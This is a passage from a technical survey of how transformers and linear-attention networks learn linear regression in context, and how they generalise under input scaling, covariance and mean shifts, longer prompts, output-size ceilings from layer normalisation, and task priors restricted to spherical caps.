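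The full transformer and linear attention both handle rescaled weights but not rescaled inputs, and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* treats the sensitivity to input scale as the same failure mode in both. But their errors differ so much in size, in both directions, that the full transformer cannot be using linear attention's formula.

The skewed-covariance test of Garg and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A linear attention network trained on inputs with unit variance would estimate each component of w as its true value times the input variance along that axis. With long prompts, its error would be about 84 times that of always predicting zero, and nearly all of it would come from the axis with the largest variance. The full transformer's error, by contrast, levelled off.

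The linear network's errors under changed inputs come from the input covariance it stored during training, not from its prior over tasks. The posterior never uses this covariance. On training prompts, the stored matrix can stand in for an inversion and takes less computation, so the network can use it to reduce the loss. On other prompts, the network's errors are predictable exactly from the formula, but it does not behave like a general regression algorithm.

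Later theory finds the same contrast between tasks and inputs in a wider class of problems. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, study linear attention on tasks with vector outputs, where each task is an invertible matrix A and the network must predict A⁻¹x. They bound the error under a changed input covariance by a constant times the sum of three terms:

- the error on the training distribution;
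- the largest difference between the old and new input variance in any direction;
- a term for rotated axes, which shrinks as the test prompt gets longer.

More data does not reduce the middle term. Because this is an upper bound, the actual error may be smaller, but the c² formula shows that some error must remain. The formula also shows that small mismatches add little error. If the inputs have 10% more variance than the training inputs, long-prompt predictions are 10% too large, and the resulting error is 1% of the zero predictor's error.

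Cole and colleagues prove that the extra error from a change in tasks vanishes with more data if the training tasks are diverse relative to the test tasks. Training tasks are diverse in this sense if every parameter setting that is optimal for them, with unlimited examples, is also optimal for the test tasks. This condition can fail when the outputs are vectors. For example, if all the training matrices are symmetric and share the same eigenvectors, some networks have no error on them in the long-prompt limit but a substantial error on matrices with other eigenvectors.

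### Training on varied covariances

An obvious remedy is to vary the input covariance during training, so that no single stored matrix fits every prompt. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* analyses this case too. Each training prompt gets its own diagonal covariance, with an independent random variance λ for each axis. The layer still has only one matrix to learn. If its entry for an axis is g, then with long prompts the network estimates gλ times the true weight along that axis. An error in this weight affects the squared prediction error in proportion to λ, so training minimises the average of λ(gλ − 1)². The solution is

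g = E[λ²] / E[λ³].

For exponentially distributed variances with mean 1, E[λ²] is 2 and E[λ³] is 6, so g is 1/3. An axis with variance 3 gets the right weight, an axis with variance 1 gets a third of the right weight, and an axis with variance 6 gets twice the right weight. Averaged over new covariances, the prediction is one third of the true value.

The remaining error is also a third of the zero predictor's, even though the test prompts come from the training distribution and contain unlimited examples. A network trained on unit variances would have three times the zero predictor's error on these prompts. Varied training therefore helps the one-layer network mainly by making its predictions smaller. The network still cannot adapt to each prompt's covariance, because no fixed matrix is the inverse of many different covariances.

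Deeper nonlinear transformers do not have this limitation. The same paper trained GPT-2-style models on prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. Some models were trained on inputs with unit variances and others on inputs with exponentially distributed variances. The test inputs had either unit variances or random variances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9, equivalent to scaling the inputs by 1, 2 or 3.

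The models trained on unit variances handled random variances at the original scale. A network with a fixed matrix could not do this, so these models must adjust at least partly to the prompt's own covariance. They failed when the variances were 4 or 9 times larger. The models trained on random variances did better on these prompts but still did not match least squares at a factor of 9. The training prior allows such prompts, but none will have occurred in training. Varied training appears to have widened the range of inputs the models can handle but left them sensitive to scale, unlike least squares.

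Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the remedy on a wider set of unfamiliar inputs. Their transformers predicted both the output in 8-dimensional linear regression and the uncertainty of that prediction. They drew eight input variances uniformly between 0 and 2 for each training prompt, and compared the resulting transformers with ones trained on unit variances. All four test distributions include variances above 2.

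| Test inputs | Variances | Axes |
|---|---|---|
| large | 4 in every direction | any |
| slowly decreasing | 8, 4, 2.7, … down to 1 | coordinate axes |
| quickly decreasing | 8, 2, 0.9, … down to 0.125 | coordinate axes |
| rotated | 8, 4, 2.7, … down to 1 | new random axes for each prompt |

The transformers with varied training came closer to the Bayes predictor on all four, in both prediction and uncertainty. The rotated case is the most informative because coordinates were never correlated within a training prompt, so a network that had only learned to rescale each coordinate separately would gain little there. Liu and colleagues describe a covariance stored in the weights as a statistical shortcut, which improves accuracy on the training distribution but can reduce it elsewhere. Their results fit the view that more varied training makes such shortcuts less useful.

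### Shifted means and set-based networks

The input distribution can also change in its mean. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, used such a shift to ask whether transformers have an advantage over simpler networks. Their alternative is a set-based network, which has the order-independence of regression built in. It computes

ψ(ρ(average of φ(xᵢ, yᵢ)), x),

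where φ, ρ and ψ are ordinary feed-forward networks. Both formulas above fit this pattern. For linear attention, φ only has to output yᵢxᵢ. For least squares, it also has to output xᵢxᵢᵀ, and ρ has to invert the average. On paper, then, the set-based network suits the task well.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained set-based networks with between 4 and 26 layers and transformers with 12 or 16. Both were trained in 10 dimensions on standard normal inputs, with and without output noise. At test time the inputs had a mean of 2 in every coordinate (the mild shift) or 4 (the severe shift). On prompts without a shift, both kinds of network learned from the examples, and the transformers came closer to least squares. Under the mild shift, the transformers lost accuracy gradually while the set-based networks became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither could learn from the prompt, although without noise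 ten examples are enough for least squares to recover w exactly.

Even the mild shift is large, raising the mean squared length of an input from 10 to 50, a value that a training input reaches only about once in four million draws. The severe shift raises it to 170. In the orthant test of Garg and colleagues, the example inputs also had a nonzero mean, but their squared length was normalised, and the transformer's error stayed small. This suggests that much of the error under the mean shift comes from the length of the inputs, though the two experiments also differ in dimension and in how far the mean moves.

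Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also found that how a network ranked against the others on ordinary prompts did not predict how it ranked on shifted ones. The set-based networks had the right symmetry built in but were no more robust than transformers.

### Prompts longer than those in training

A prompt can also fall outside the training distribution by having more examples than the training prompts. Extra examples give least squares and the Bayes predictor more information, and the linear-attention formula behaves almost the same way. It divides by the number of examples in the prompt, so it remains stable at any length, but g still depends on the training length N. For the 20-dimensional network trained on 40 examples, the normalised error falls from 0.34 at 40 examples to 0.21 at 100, where a network trained on 100 would reach 0.17. With unlimited examples, the first network's error settles at 0.12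 because its predictions remain a third too small.

GPT-2-style models behave much less smoothly. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, their error jumped once the test prompt was longer than the training prompts. This happened with both fixed and random covariances. The jump seemed smaller on prompts with higher variance, which the paper could not explain. It conjectures that the jump comes from the position encodings, the vectors that mark each item's place in the sequence. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, starting from random values, and training changes a vector only if some prompt reaches that position. On a longer prompt, the later examples therefore carry random vectors that were never used in training. Saglam and colleagues gave the same explanation for the loss of accuracy in the original pretrained models.

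Liu and colleagues tested this explanation. They point out that the software library used in the earlier studies adds position encodings by default. They trained transformers on prompts of up to 44 examples and tested them on up to 100, measuring how far the predicted uncertainty was from the Bayes predictor's. Beyond 44 examples, the predictions became much worse with ordinary position encodings but stayed close to the Bayes predictor's without them.

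Two further versions started each training prompt's position count at a random offset, so the network was trained on high position numbers but never on long prompts. This greatly improved accuracy at those positions. Long prompts were still new to the network, so the unfamiliar encodings must have caused most of the failure. But even without encodings, transformers trained only on prompts of 45 to 100 examples did worse on prompts with fewer than 20.

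*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise account of how a network uses the extra examples when position encodings do not interfere, though for a related problem, Poisson empirical Bayes. Each of n hidden rates is drawn from the same unknown distribution and produces one observed count, which follows a Poisson distribution with that rate as its mean. The network estimates all the rates from all the counts. The unknown distribution corresponds to the task, and a longer sequence provides more information about it. Performance is measured by regret, which is the network's squared error minus that of an estimator that knows the distribution.

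A transformer trained on sequences of 512 counts continued to improve on longer ones, but the gains could level off. Cannella and colleagues attribute the leveling off to the network's symmetry. Because the network has no position encodings or masking, each estimate depends only on its own count and the relative frequencies of all the counts. Repeating a sequence of 512 counts to make 1,024 leaves the frequencies unchanged, so every estimate stays the same. The network therefore treats a long sequence as if it contained only as much evidence as a training sequence with the same frequencies.

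In Bayesian terms, a network that matches the Bayes predictor at the training length n will use a fractional posterior on a longer sequence of length m:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodᵅ, with α = n/m.

If the sequence is k times as long as the training length, the exponent weakens the evidence by a factor of k. Cannella and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of training priors, the regret is then at most of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. A proper posterior would reduce it to order 1/m.

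They also tested this on transformers trained on small priors with 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions, for which they could compute every fractional posterior exactly. Across several training and test lengths, the transformers' estimates were closest to the fractional posterior with an exponent of about n/m. On these test sequences, which were longer than any in training, the networks gave the evidence less weight than Bayesian updating would, by a predictable amount.

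The symmetry argument also applies to regression with noisy outputs. Raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power α is equivalent to dividing the noise variance by α. A network without position information that matches ridge regression at length n would therefore use a penalty of σ²m/n at length m, whereas the Bayes predictor's penalty stays at σ². With noise-free outputs, the penalty is zero at every length, so the same network would still match least squares. The argument does not apply to GPT-2-style models, because their masking lets each position use only earlier ones and their positional encodings mark the order of the examples.

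## Inputs and outputs larger than any seen in training

Garg and colleagues scaled weights and inputs by at most a factor of 3. Omar Naim, Nicholas Asher and their co-authors went up to a factor of 10, on problems that two examples are enough to solve. They conclude that transformers do not learn in context by running a regression algorithm. Some of their results do suggest this, but much of the error has a simpler explanation, which is that these networks cannot output numbers above a certain size.

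### Error as the range widens

*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Asher and Guilhem Fouilhé, 2024) uses noiseless, single-input functions f(x) = ax + b. In the main experiments, a, b and the inputs all follow a standard normal distribution during training. The models range from one layer with one attention head to 18 layers with eight heads. During testing, the inputs remain standard normal, but a and b have a standard deviation of σ.

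| σ | Zero predictor | 1 layer, 1 head | 6 layers | 12 layers | 18 layers | Three nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 19 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 52 | 27 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 199 | 153 | 88 | 74 | 65 | 4.0 |

At σ = 3, the 12-layer transformer's error is 1.6% of the zero predictor's, which is consistent with the robustness Garg and colleagues found, but at σ = 10 it rises to 37%. The nearest-neighbour rule (last column) is less accurate than the 12-layer transformer on ordinary prompts, but at σ = 10 its error is 18 times smaller because its predictions grow in proportion to the example outputs.

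In a follow-up, *Analyzing limits for in-context learning*, Naim and Asher (2025) trained a separate 12-layer model for each polynomial degree from 1 to 6, with coefficients and inputs drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. On such prompts, every model's error was below 0.3% of the error from always predicting zero. When the test coefficients ranged up to 3 in absolute value, the error rose to between 6% and 15% of that baseline, and when they ranged up to 10, it was between 53% and 68%. The polynomial degree had little effect on the error.

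Training on a wider range helped, up to a point. With test coefficients of up to 10, the original degree-1 model had an error of 27. Training on coefficients and inputs between −5 and 5 reduced this to 1.6, and training between −10 and 10 reduced it to 0.5. But on test coefficients between −1 and 1, the model trained between −10 and 10 had an error of 0.13, against 0.000009 for the original. A model trained between −100 and 100 had errors above 2,000 on every test. Its training outputs are typically about 3,300 in size, so a squared error of 2,200, or a typical miss of 47, is small on that scale, and improving on small outputs would barely lower the squared-error training loss.

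### Boundary values

When the true outputs grow large enough, the predictions stop following the function. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher call the levels at which this happens boundary values. With coefficients and inputs between −5 and 5, the largest possible training output is 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. A model trained on that distribution followed f(x) = 9x well until the outputs reached about 30 or −30. Beyond that its predictions stayed flat near those values, and further out they varied erratically between them.

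One conjecture is that the model memorises the largest and smallest outputs it saw in training. This fits the uniform case but not the Gaussian one, where predictions had a ceiling of about 13.7 for a 12-layer model and about 12 for a 6-layer model. Training included about 1.3 billion outputs. With standard normal coefficients and inputs, about 500 of them should exceed 13.7 in absolute value, and the largest should be near 20. The ceiling therefore seems to depend on how common large outputs were and on the network's capacity, rather than on a single remembered maximum.

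However, larger models do not always have lower errors. Among models trained on coefficients between −5 and 5, at σ = 10 the 6-layer model had an error of 15 and the 12-layer model had an error of 64.

Naim and Asher also use "boundary value" in a second sense, for the constants that predictions settle at when the examples are held fixed and the query grows. There is one constant for large positive queries and another for large negative ones. For a degree-1 model with a nonlinear embedding and readout, the constants were −0.39 and 0.15, although its training outputs ranged from −2 to 2. These constants cannot be general limits on the model's output, since it accurately predicts larger values on ordinary prompts.

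### Stored sequences or a limited algorithm

The 2024 paper hypothesizes that the attention layers store many input-output mappings during training, and that the models use these instead of performing regression. A model uses the first example in a prompt to select stored mappings that pass close to it, narrows the selection with each further example, and interpolates between those that remain. On this hypothesis, if the right output is slightly out of range, the closest stored value is the boundary value. If it is far out of range, nothing stored is close, and the prediction is arbitrary or near 0. More layers help because they can store more mappings.

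Naim, Fouilhé and Asher do not claim to have shown that transformers work this way, but they rule out two simpler explanations. The training set is too large for the network to memorise. The network also can't be averaging the outputs of neighbouring examples, because a model given f(x) = x at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 predicted 0.41 at 0.4, which is higher than any average of the example outputs.

The alternative is a limited algorithm, in which the network fits roughly the right line but cannot output large numbers. Both accounts predict a ceiling, but their predictions differ for steep lines with moderate outputs, which have no close match in training but stay below the ceiling. The model that followed 9x up to 30 was never trained on a function with a slope above 5. The polynomial-study model trained between −5 and 5 had only 4% of the zero predictor's error on coefficients of up to 10, where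 the outputs never exceed 20. Both results favour the limited algorithm.

The average errors allow a sharper comparison. For degree 1 with coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1, one can calculate the errors of two methods. The first fits every line exactly, then cuts its predictions off at ±2, the largest output possible in training. The second is the Bayes predictor in the limit of vanishing noise, which chooses the allowed line closest to the examples. With many examples, it in effect cuts the slope and intercept off at ±1. The last two columns give errors that the workshop version of *Analyzing limits for in-context learning*, by Naim, Bolte and Asher, reports for models trained with and without layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network.

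| Largest coefficient | Zero predictor | Nearest allowed line | Exact line, cut off at ±2 | Transformer | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 11 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 22 | 14 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 44 | 32 | 26 | 28 | 25 |

The transformer's errors are close to those of the exact line with a cutoff. With 100 test functions per row, the remaining differences could be chance. The nearest allowed line does much worse at moderate scales, with seven times the transformer's error when coefficients reach 2. So in this case the transformer does not fall back on the tasks its prior allows. Its individual predictions may still differ from those of the exact line with a cutoff, even though the average errors are similar.

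Other results are inconsistent with a correct algorithm whose output is capped. For the 12-layer model with Gaussian training, a cutoff at 13.7 would produce an error of about 41 at σ = 10, but the measured error was 74. Sorting the examples by input lowered errors at large σ by about a fifth, although their order doesn't affect least squares. The strongest evidence comes from Naim and Asher, who trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it between −1 and 0. Its accuracy dropped sharply as soon as the inputs became negative, which a limit on output size can't explain because these inputs are no larger in magnitude than those in training.

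In a 10-dimensional experiment, unfamiliar inputs also hurt accuracy more than large outputs did. Each task was a random network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. On ordinary prompts, the transformer's error was 23% of the zero predictor's. Multiplying the outputs by 10 raised it to 79%, but merely tripling the inputs raised it to 77%. The networks have no bias terms, so tripling the inputs triples the outputs. The exact Bayes predictor could use this property to keep its relative error unchanged. The transformer had not learned the property, even though every training function had it.

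### From the embedding to the prediction

Following a single number through a GPT-2-style network shows where a ceiling could come from. Each input and each output in the prompt has its own position in the sequence. A linear layer turns the number t into a vector tw + b, for instance with 256 entries, where b includes the position encoding. This step doesn't limit the number's size, because doubling t doubles tw.

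Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Finally, it multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Suppose that w and b are at right angles, that the entries of each average to zero, and that b is k times as long as w. Before the gain and bias, the part of the normalised vector that points along w is proportional to

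t / √(t² + k²).

With k = 1, this is 0.10 for t = 0.1, 0.71 for t = 1, 0.995 for t = 10 and 0.99995 for t = 100. The output is nearly proportional to t when t is much smaller than k, and nearly constant when t is much larger. *NuTime* (2023), a paper on time-series models, studies this combination of a linear layer and layer normalisation. It proposes combining several embeddings with different bias scales so that the result can represent numbers of very different sizes.

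In GPT-2's design, each attention and feed-forward layer reads a normalised copy of the vectors and adds its result to the unnormalised originals. The example outputs reach the query's position only through attention, so they are compressed this way at least once. Training can produce a k that suits the outputs seen in training, but nothing in training favours a much larger one.

Softmax attention also limits the size of its output, which is a weighted average and so cannot be longer than the longest vector that goes into it. Large scores also concentrate the weights. Naim and Asher give the example of five scores between 1 and 1.1, which receive nearly equal weights. When the scores are multiplied by 100, the largest receives 99% of the weight. Normalisation keeps the scores from growing without limit, so this concentration is a greater risk in networks that lack normalisation.

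The last step sets a hard limit. Let z be the vector at the query's position after the last layer, h its width, and ẑ the result of subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In practice the network adds a small constant ε to the variance before dividing, so

‖ẑ‖² = h · Var(z) / (Var(z) + ε) ≤ h.

Write γ and β for the gain and bias of the final normalisation, v and c for the weights and bias of the linear readout, and γ⊙v for the entry-by-entry product. The prediction is

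ŷ = (γ⊙v)ᵀẑ + vᵀβ + c,

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|ŷ| ≤ √h · ‖γ⊙v‖ + |vᵀβ + c|.

This follows from the architecture, so it holds for every prompt, whatever the earlier layers compute. Naim and Asher prove a more general version that covers any continuous readout and RMSNorm, a common variant of layer normalisation. Least-squares predictions grow without limit as the example outputs grow, so no network of this kind can match them on all linear prompts. When the regression weights are Gaussian and there is no noise, the network must therefore depart from the Bayes predictor even inside the prior's support, though only on extremely improbable prompts.

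The bound is not enough to predict a trained model's boundary values. At a width of 256, √h is 16, so if γ⊙v has length 1, the prediction cannot exceed 16 plus the biases, but training can make γ⊙v longer. The formula explains why proportional predictions are hard to learn. Tripling z leaves the prediction almost unchanged, so the network has to change the direction of z to change the size of its prediction. It learns to do this only for predictions of the sizes that occurred in training.

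### Models with and without the final normalisation

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation just before the readout, so the bound applies to the model of Garg and colleagues and to the standard 12-layer models of Naim and Asher. It does not apply to the single linear-attention layer analysed earlier, whose predictions exactly triple when the weights triple, or to the models that Naim and colleagues trained without normalisation.

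Versions of *Analyzing limits for in-context learning* differ on what happens without normalisation. One reports that the boundary values persisted and attributes them to attention. In another, as in the workshop paper, removing normalisation eliminated the boundary values and led to much larger outputs. A final normalisation guarantees a limit on output size, but outputs can also level off for other reasons, so neither finding need conflict with the mathematics.

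Removing normalisation reduced the error tenfold when coefficients reached 2, but hardly at all when they reached 10. The ceiling therefore accounts for much of the error just outside the training range, but removing it does not produce a general algorithm. Naim and Asher prove one way such a network can fail on very large queries. As the query grows, the output of a single softmax attention layer without normalisation, biases or position encodings approaches a straight line. Its slope depends only on the trained parameters and the number of examples. The examples' values affect only the constant term, so the layer cannot learn the task's slope from them. Naim and colleagues extend the argument to deeper attention-only networks by a brief induction, whereas the later proof covers only one layer.

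They also tried to raise the ceiling by increasing the gain γ. Doubling γ in a trained model reduced the error at a coefficient range of 10 from 27 to 17 but ruined ordinary predictions, as expected, since it roughly doubles every answer. Retraining with γ fixed at 2 raised the error at that range to 39. But retraining is a weak test of the ceiling, because the bound depends on the product γ⊙v and training can shrink v to compensate.

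Softmax matters less than the final paper's emphasis on attention might suggest. Models retrained with linear attention or one of four other replacements had errors of 28 to 38 at a coefficient range of 10, no better than the original. A set-based network with neither attention nor normalisation had an error of 42, close to that of always predicting zero. Removing the bound on predictions helps little unless training or the architecture makes predictions proportional to the outputs.

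Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, attribute more of the failure to the architecture. They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions, keeping the spread of the inputs fixed. When they made the weight vectors ten times larger, the squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. It would have risen by a factor of 10² if the predictions had scaled in proportion to the outputs. They trace part of the problem to multiplication, which every step of gradient descent requires. A single softmax attention head cannot square its input exactly, and even 8-layer transformers learned to multiply only to a squared error of about 10⁻⁶.

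They then trained networks built entirely from additions and multiplications. When applied repeatedly, these networks had a performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. The comparison is not quite even, because the new networks were trained to reproduce single steps of gradient descent, while the transformer had to find an algorithm from examples. The results show that a suitable architecture can carry out a general method, but they do not show that it would discover one from examples.

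### Rescaling the prompt

If large numbers are the problem, one can remove them before the network reads the prompt. Choose a scale s from the example outputs, such as their largest absolute value, and use

ŷ = s · f(X, y/s, x),

where f is the trained network, X the example inputs, y their outputs and x the query. Multiplying all outputs by 10 now multiplies s by 10, leaves the network's prompt unchanged and multiplies the prediction by 10. The whole procedure has the proportionality of least squares and no ceiling, although the network inside it still has one.

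Rescaling the inputs is just as easy for linear functions without an intercept. Garg and colleagues' model had an error of 0.30 when all inputs were a third of their usual size. Multiplying those inputs by 3 would produce a prompt with inputs of the usual size and weights a third of the usual size, and the model's error on such prompts was 0.0012. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the prompt contains 800 input values, enough to estimate the scale to within a few percent. Prediction models for tables, such as TabPFN-3, also preprocess their data.

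Normalising outputs can increase error when the examples in a prompt don't reflect the function's scale. Naim and Asher normalised the outputs of each prompt for degree-1 functions. Accuracy improved far outside the training range, but on ordinary prompts the error rose from 0.000009 to 0.10, nearly a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. Short prompts are a likely source of such errors. For example, if f(x) = x, a prompt might have examples at 0.01 and −0.02 and a query at 0.9. Dividing the outputs by 0.02 gives 0.5 and −1, so the network has to fit a slope of 50 and predict 45 instead of 0.9, although its training outputs never exceeded 2.

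Several problems remain even with a good estimate of the scale:

- A single factor does not change the relative spread of inputs in different directions, so skewed inputs stay skewed.
- If only the query is extreme, dividing everything by its size squeezes the examples together near zero.
- Rescaling the inputs of a polynomial changes its coefficients unequally. If inputs range up to 3 and one divides them by 3, the linear coefficient triples but the cubic one grows by a factor of 27.
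- With noisy outputs, larger weights call for a smaller ridge penalty relative to the noise. Dividing the outputs by s shrinks signal and noise together, and a network that has learned a fixed penalty will keep using it.

Rescaling can also remove information that a Bayesian predictor would use. If the prior contains only the slopes 1 and 3, the size of the outputs distinguishes them, and rescaling removes that difference. For Gaussian weights and a fixed noise level, rescaling loses nothing, because ridge regression's predictions are already proportional to the outputs.

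A more thorough remedy is to build the proportionality into the network. Naim and Asher trained a hybrid in which a transformer converts the inputs into 16 features, without access to the outputs, and an exact ridge regression then fits the outputs to those features. Its error was 0.0007 on ordinary prompts. When coefficients reached 10, its error rose to 0.08, roughly the hundredfold increase that proportional predictions imply, while the original transformer's error was 27. The hybrid is robust to larger outputs by construction, but its features come from a transformer trained on a limited range of inputs, and the test did not change the range of inputs.

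## Weight vectors drawn from part of a sphere

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Chase Goddard, Lindsay Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies weight vectors that have ordinary length but zero probability under the training prior. A Gaussian prior, by contrast, gives even very long vectors some probability. In the paper's main experiments, every weight vector has length 1, so each task is a point on the unit sphere in 10 dimensions. Training tasks come only from a cap, the set of points within an angle φ of a fixed direction v. The cap is half the sphere at φ = 90° and the whole sphere at φ = 180°. Test tasks come from bands 5° wide at any angle from v, and the band that starts at 175° lies opposite the centre of the cap.

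The inputs are standard normal, so a model that predicts with weights ŵ has an expected squared error of ‖ŵ − w‖² on top of the noise. Excluding the noise, a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, and a model that predicts with −w has an error of 4.

Goddard and colleagues used a GPT-2-style transformer with 10 layers, 8 attention heads and a width of 128. Each prompt has 50 examples, and they tested how well the model predicts the last output from the 49 complete pairs before it. They trained 12 models, one for each cap from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each model saw about 7.4 million prompts, each with a new weight vector drawn from that model's cap.

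### A threshold near 120 degrees

Without noise, models trained on caps narrower than about 120° predicted well for new tasks inside the cap and badly for tasks outside it. Models trained on wider caps had low error in every band, including the one opposite the cap's centre. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135°. Repeating the experiment with new initial weights and new training tasks gave consistent results. The cap widths increased in steps of 15°, so the threshold cannot be located more precisely than that.

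To locate the change, Goddard and colleagues divided the standard deviation of a model's error across test bands by the mean error. Least squares treats all directions alike, so a model that behaves like least squares should have a ratio near zero. The ratio dropped sharply at the threshold.

The threshold was about 120° in both 10 and 3 dimensions. A 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere in 10 dimensions, because most of the surface lies near the equator, but only 75% in 3 dimensions. This suggests that wide-cap models don't succeed just because their training covers nearly the whole sphere. Networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers also had the same threshold.

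Similar transitions appeared in other problems:

- When the output was only whether wᵀx is positive, the threshold was about 135°.
- When the tasks were small ReLU networks with 12 parameters, and each layer's parameters came from a cap on its own sphere, it was again about 135°.
- When all 12 parameters came from a cap on a single sphere, it was about 60°. This figure is hard to compare with the others. Near the centre of that cap the output weights are close to zero, so the outputs and the errors are small whatever the model does.
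- When the weights covered the whole sphere and the inputs came from a cap, the transition was at about 105°, but much noisier.

Goddard and colleagues suggest that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's networks failed on shifted inputs because their training inputs were not varied enough. The experiment with inputs from a cap partly supports this, but it changes only the inputs' direction, not their length.

### The Bayes predictor for a cap

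The prior is uniform on the cap and zero elsewhere, so the posterior weights each allowed task by its likelihood, as it does for a finite list. If the true weight vector is w and the noise variance is σ², the squared error of an allowed task u on one example averages ‖u − w‖² + σ². A point farther from w therefore loses weight exponentially as examples accumulate, and the posterior concentrates on the allowed task nearest to w. For a target at angle δ outside the cap, that task is on the rim, at an angle of δ − φ from w, and the error tends to

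‖u − w‖² = 2 − 2 cos(δ − φ).

A target at 175° lies 55° outside a 120° cap, and the Bayes predictor's error is 0.85. The same target lies 115° outside a 60° cap, and the error is 2.8. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and the Bayes predictor does worse than this whenever the target lies more than 60° outside the cap. For targets at 175°, that includes every cap narrower than 115°.

These are limits for long prompts. With 49 examples, the posterior favours the allowed tasks that best fit those examples, which may not be the ones closest to w. For a target nearly opposite the cap's centre, all points on the rim are almost equally far away. With a 120° cap, they lie between 55° and 65° from the target, so the error can rise from 0.85 to as much as 1.15 if the posterior settles on the wrong one. For noise-free prompts, these figures again refer to the limit of vanishing noise.

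The posterior mean lies in the convex hull of the cap, which is the set of all averages of points in the cap. Goddard and colleagues write that it must lie in the cap itself, which is not quite right, because an average of different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. With φ = 180° and no examples, for instance, the posterior mean is the centre of the sphere. The table gives the Bayes predictor's error for a target at 175°, before any examples and in the limit of many examples. The last column gives the lowest error that any average of allowed tasks could have.

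| Half-angle of cap | Share of sphere | No examples | Many examples | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 60° | 6% | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 90° | 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 120° | 94% | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 135° | 99% | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

For caps of up to 90°, the Bayes predictor's final error is higher than its error before seeing any examples. Its estimate starts as a short average vector and ends as a full-length one that still points in the wrong direction.

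The correction lowers the floor for a 120° cap from 0.85 to 0.25 but does not change the paper's conclusion. Above the threshold, noise-free errors are close to zero even in the opposite band, so the transformers are not using any average of tasks from their cap.

### Why the transformer beats the Bayes predictor

Goddard and colleagues point out that the transformers do better than the Bayes predictor on these tasks only because they don't follow its formula on every prompt. A network that did would give the nearest allowed task, as the Bayes predictor does.

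The Bayes predictor is easy to beat when the cap is narrow. With a 45° cap, its error in the opposite band is about 3.3, so a model could score far better by ignoring the examples and predicting zero. The paper reports some generalisation beyond the cap for models trained on caps of 45° or more, but only the wide-cap models clearly infer the right task from the examples.

The comparison also does not prove that training fell measurably short of its optimum. Without noise, long prompts from the opposite band are outside the support of the training distribution, so the training loss does not constrain the answers to them. With noise, they are inside the support but so unlikely that they barely affect the loss. For example, with a 120° cap, a noise variance of 0.25 and 49 examples, a typical set of outputs from a target at 175° is about 10³⁶ times less likely under the nearest allowed task than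 under the true one. A network could therefore answer these prompts in any way and still have almost the lowest possible training loss.

The results do show that, above the threshold, the network continues to act like least squares on prompts for which training did not determine its behaviour. It does not fall back on the nearest task its prior allows.

### Short prompts and shorter weights

Models trained on narrow caps fail outside them, but those trained on caps of up to about 90° did better than least squares on short prompts from their own cap. In a calculation for 10 dimensions without noise, the error of least squares falls steadily from 1 with no examples to 0 with ten. A model that always answered with the average task of its cap would have an error of 0.055 for a 15° cap, 0.63 for a 60° cap and 0.93 for a 90° cap. Least squares needs all ten examples to do better than this model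 on a 15° cap.

The model trained on the narrowest cap, 15°, lost its advantage on long prompts and did worse than least squares. Models trained on caps above the threshold were close to least squares at every prompt length, although their error never reached zero. For a 120° cap the average task scores 0.999, so knowing the cap barely helps before the first example. A network that ignored the cap would lose little accuracy in training.

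Goddard and colleagues also tested models on spheres of other radii, keeping the angle of the cap the same. Models trained on caps of about 45° or more generalised to weight vectors shorter than 1, although every weight vector in training had length 1. With many examples, the Bayes predictor would use the weight vector of length 1 in the same direction, giving an error of (1 − R)² at radius R. At R = 0.5 this is 0.25, the same error as always predicting zero.

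A network can thus handle shorter weight vectors long before it can handle new directions. The convex hull may explain this. On short training prompts, the best answer is an average of many tasks, which is a linear function with a weight vector shorter than 1. The network has therefore been trained to produce such functions, though not in response to long prompts. It has not been trained to produce functions with weight vectors longer than 1, and the paper claims generalisation only for shorter ones.

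### Number of tasks and spread of tasks

In the experiments so far, every training prompt had a new weight vector. With a finite list of training tasks, both the number of tasks and their spread matter. Raventós and colleagues varied only the number, drawing their lists from the full Gaussian distribution, so new test tasks came from the same region as the listed ones. As described earlier, when the number of tasks was below a threshold of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵, more training moved models toward the Bayes predictor for the list (the list predictor), and above the threshold it moved them toward ridge regression.

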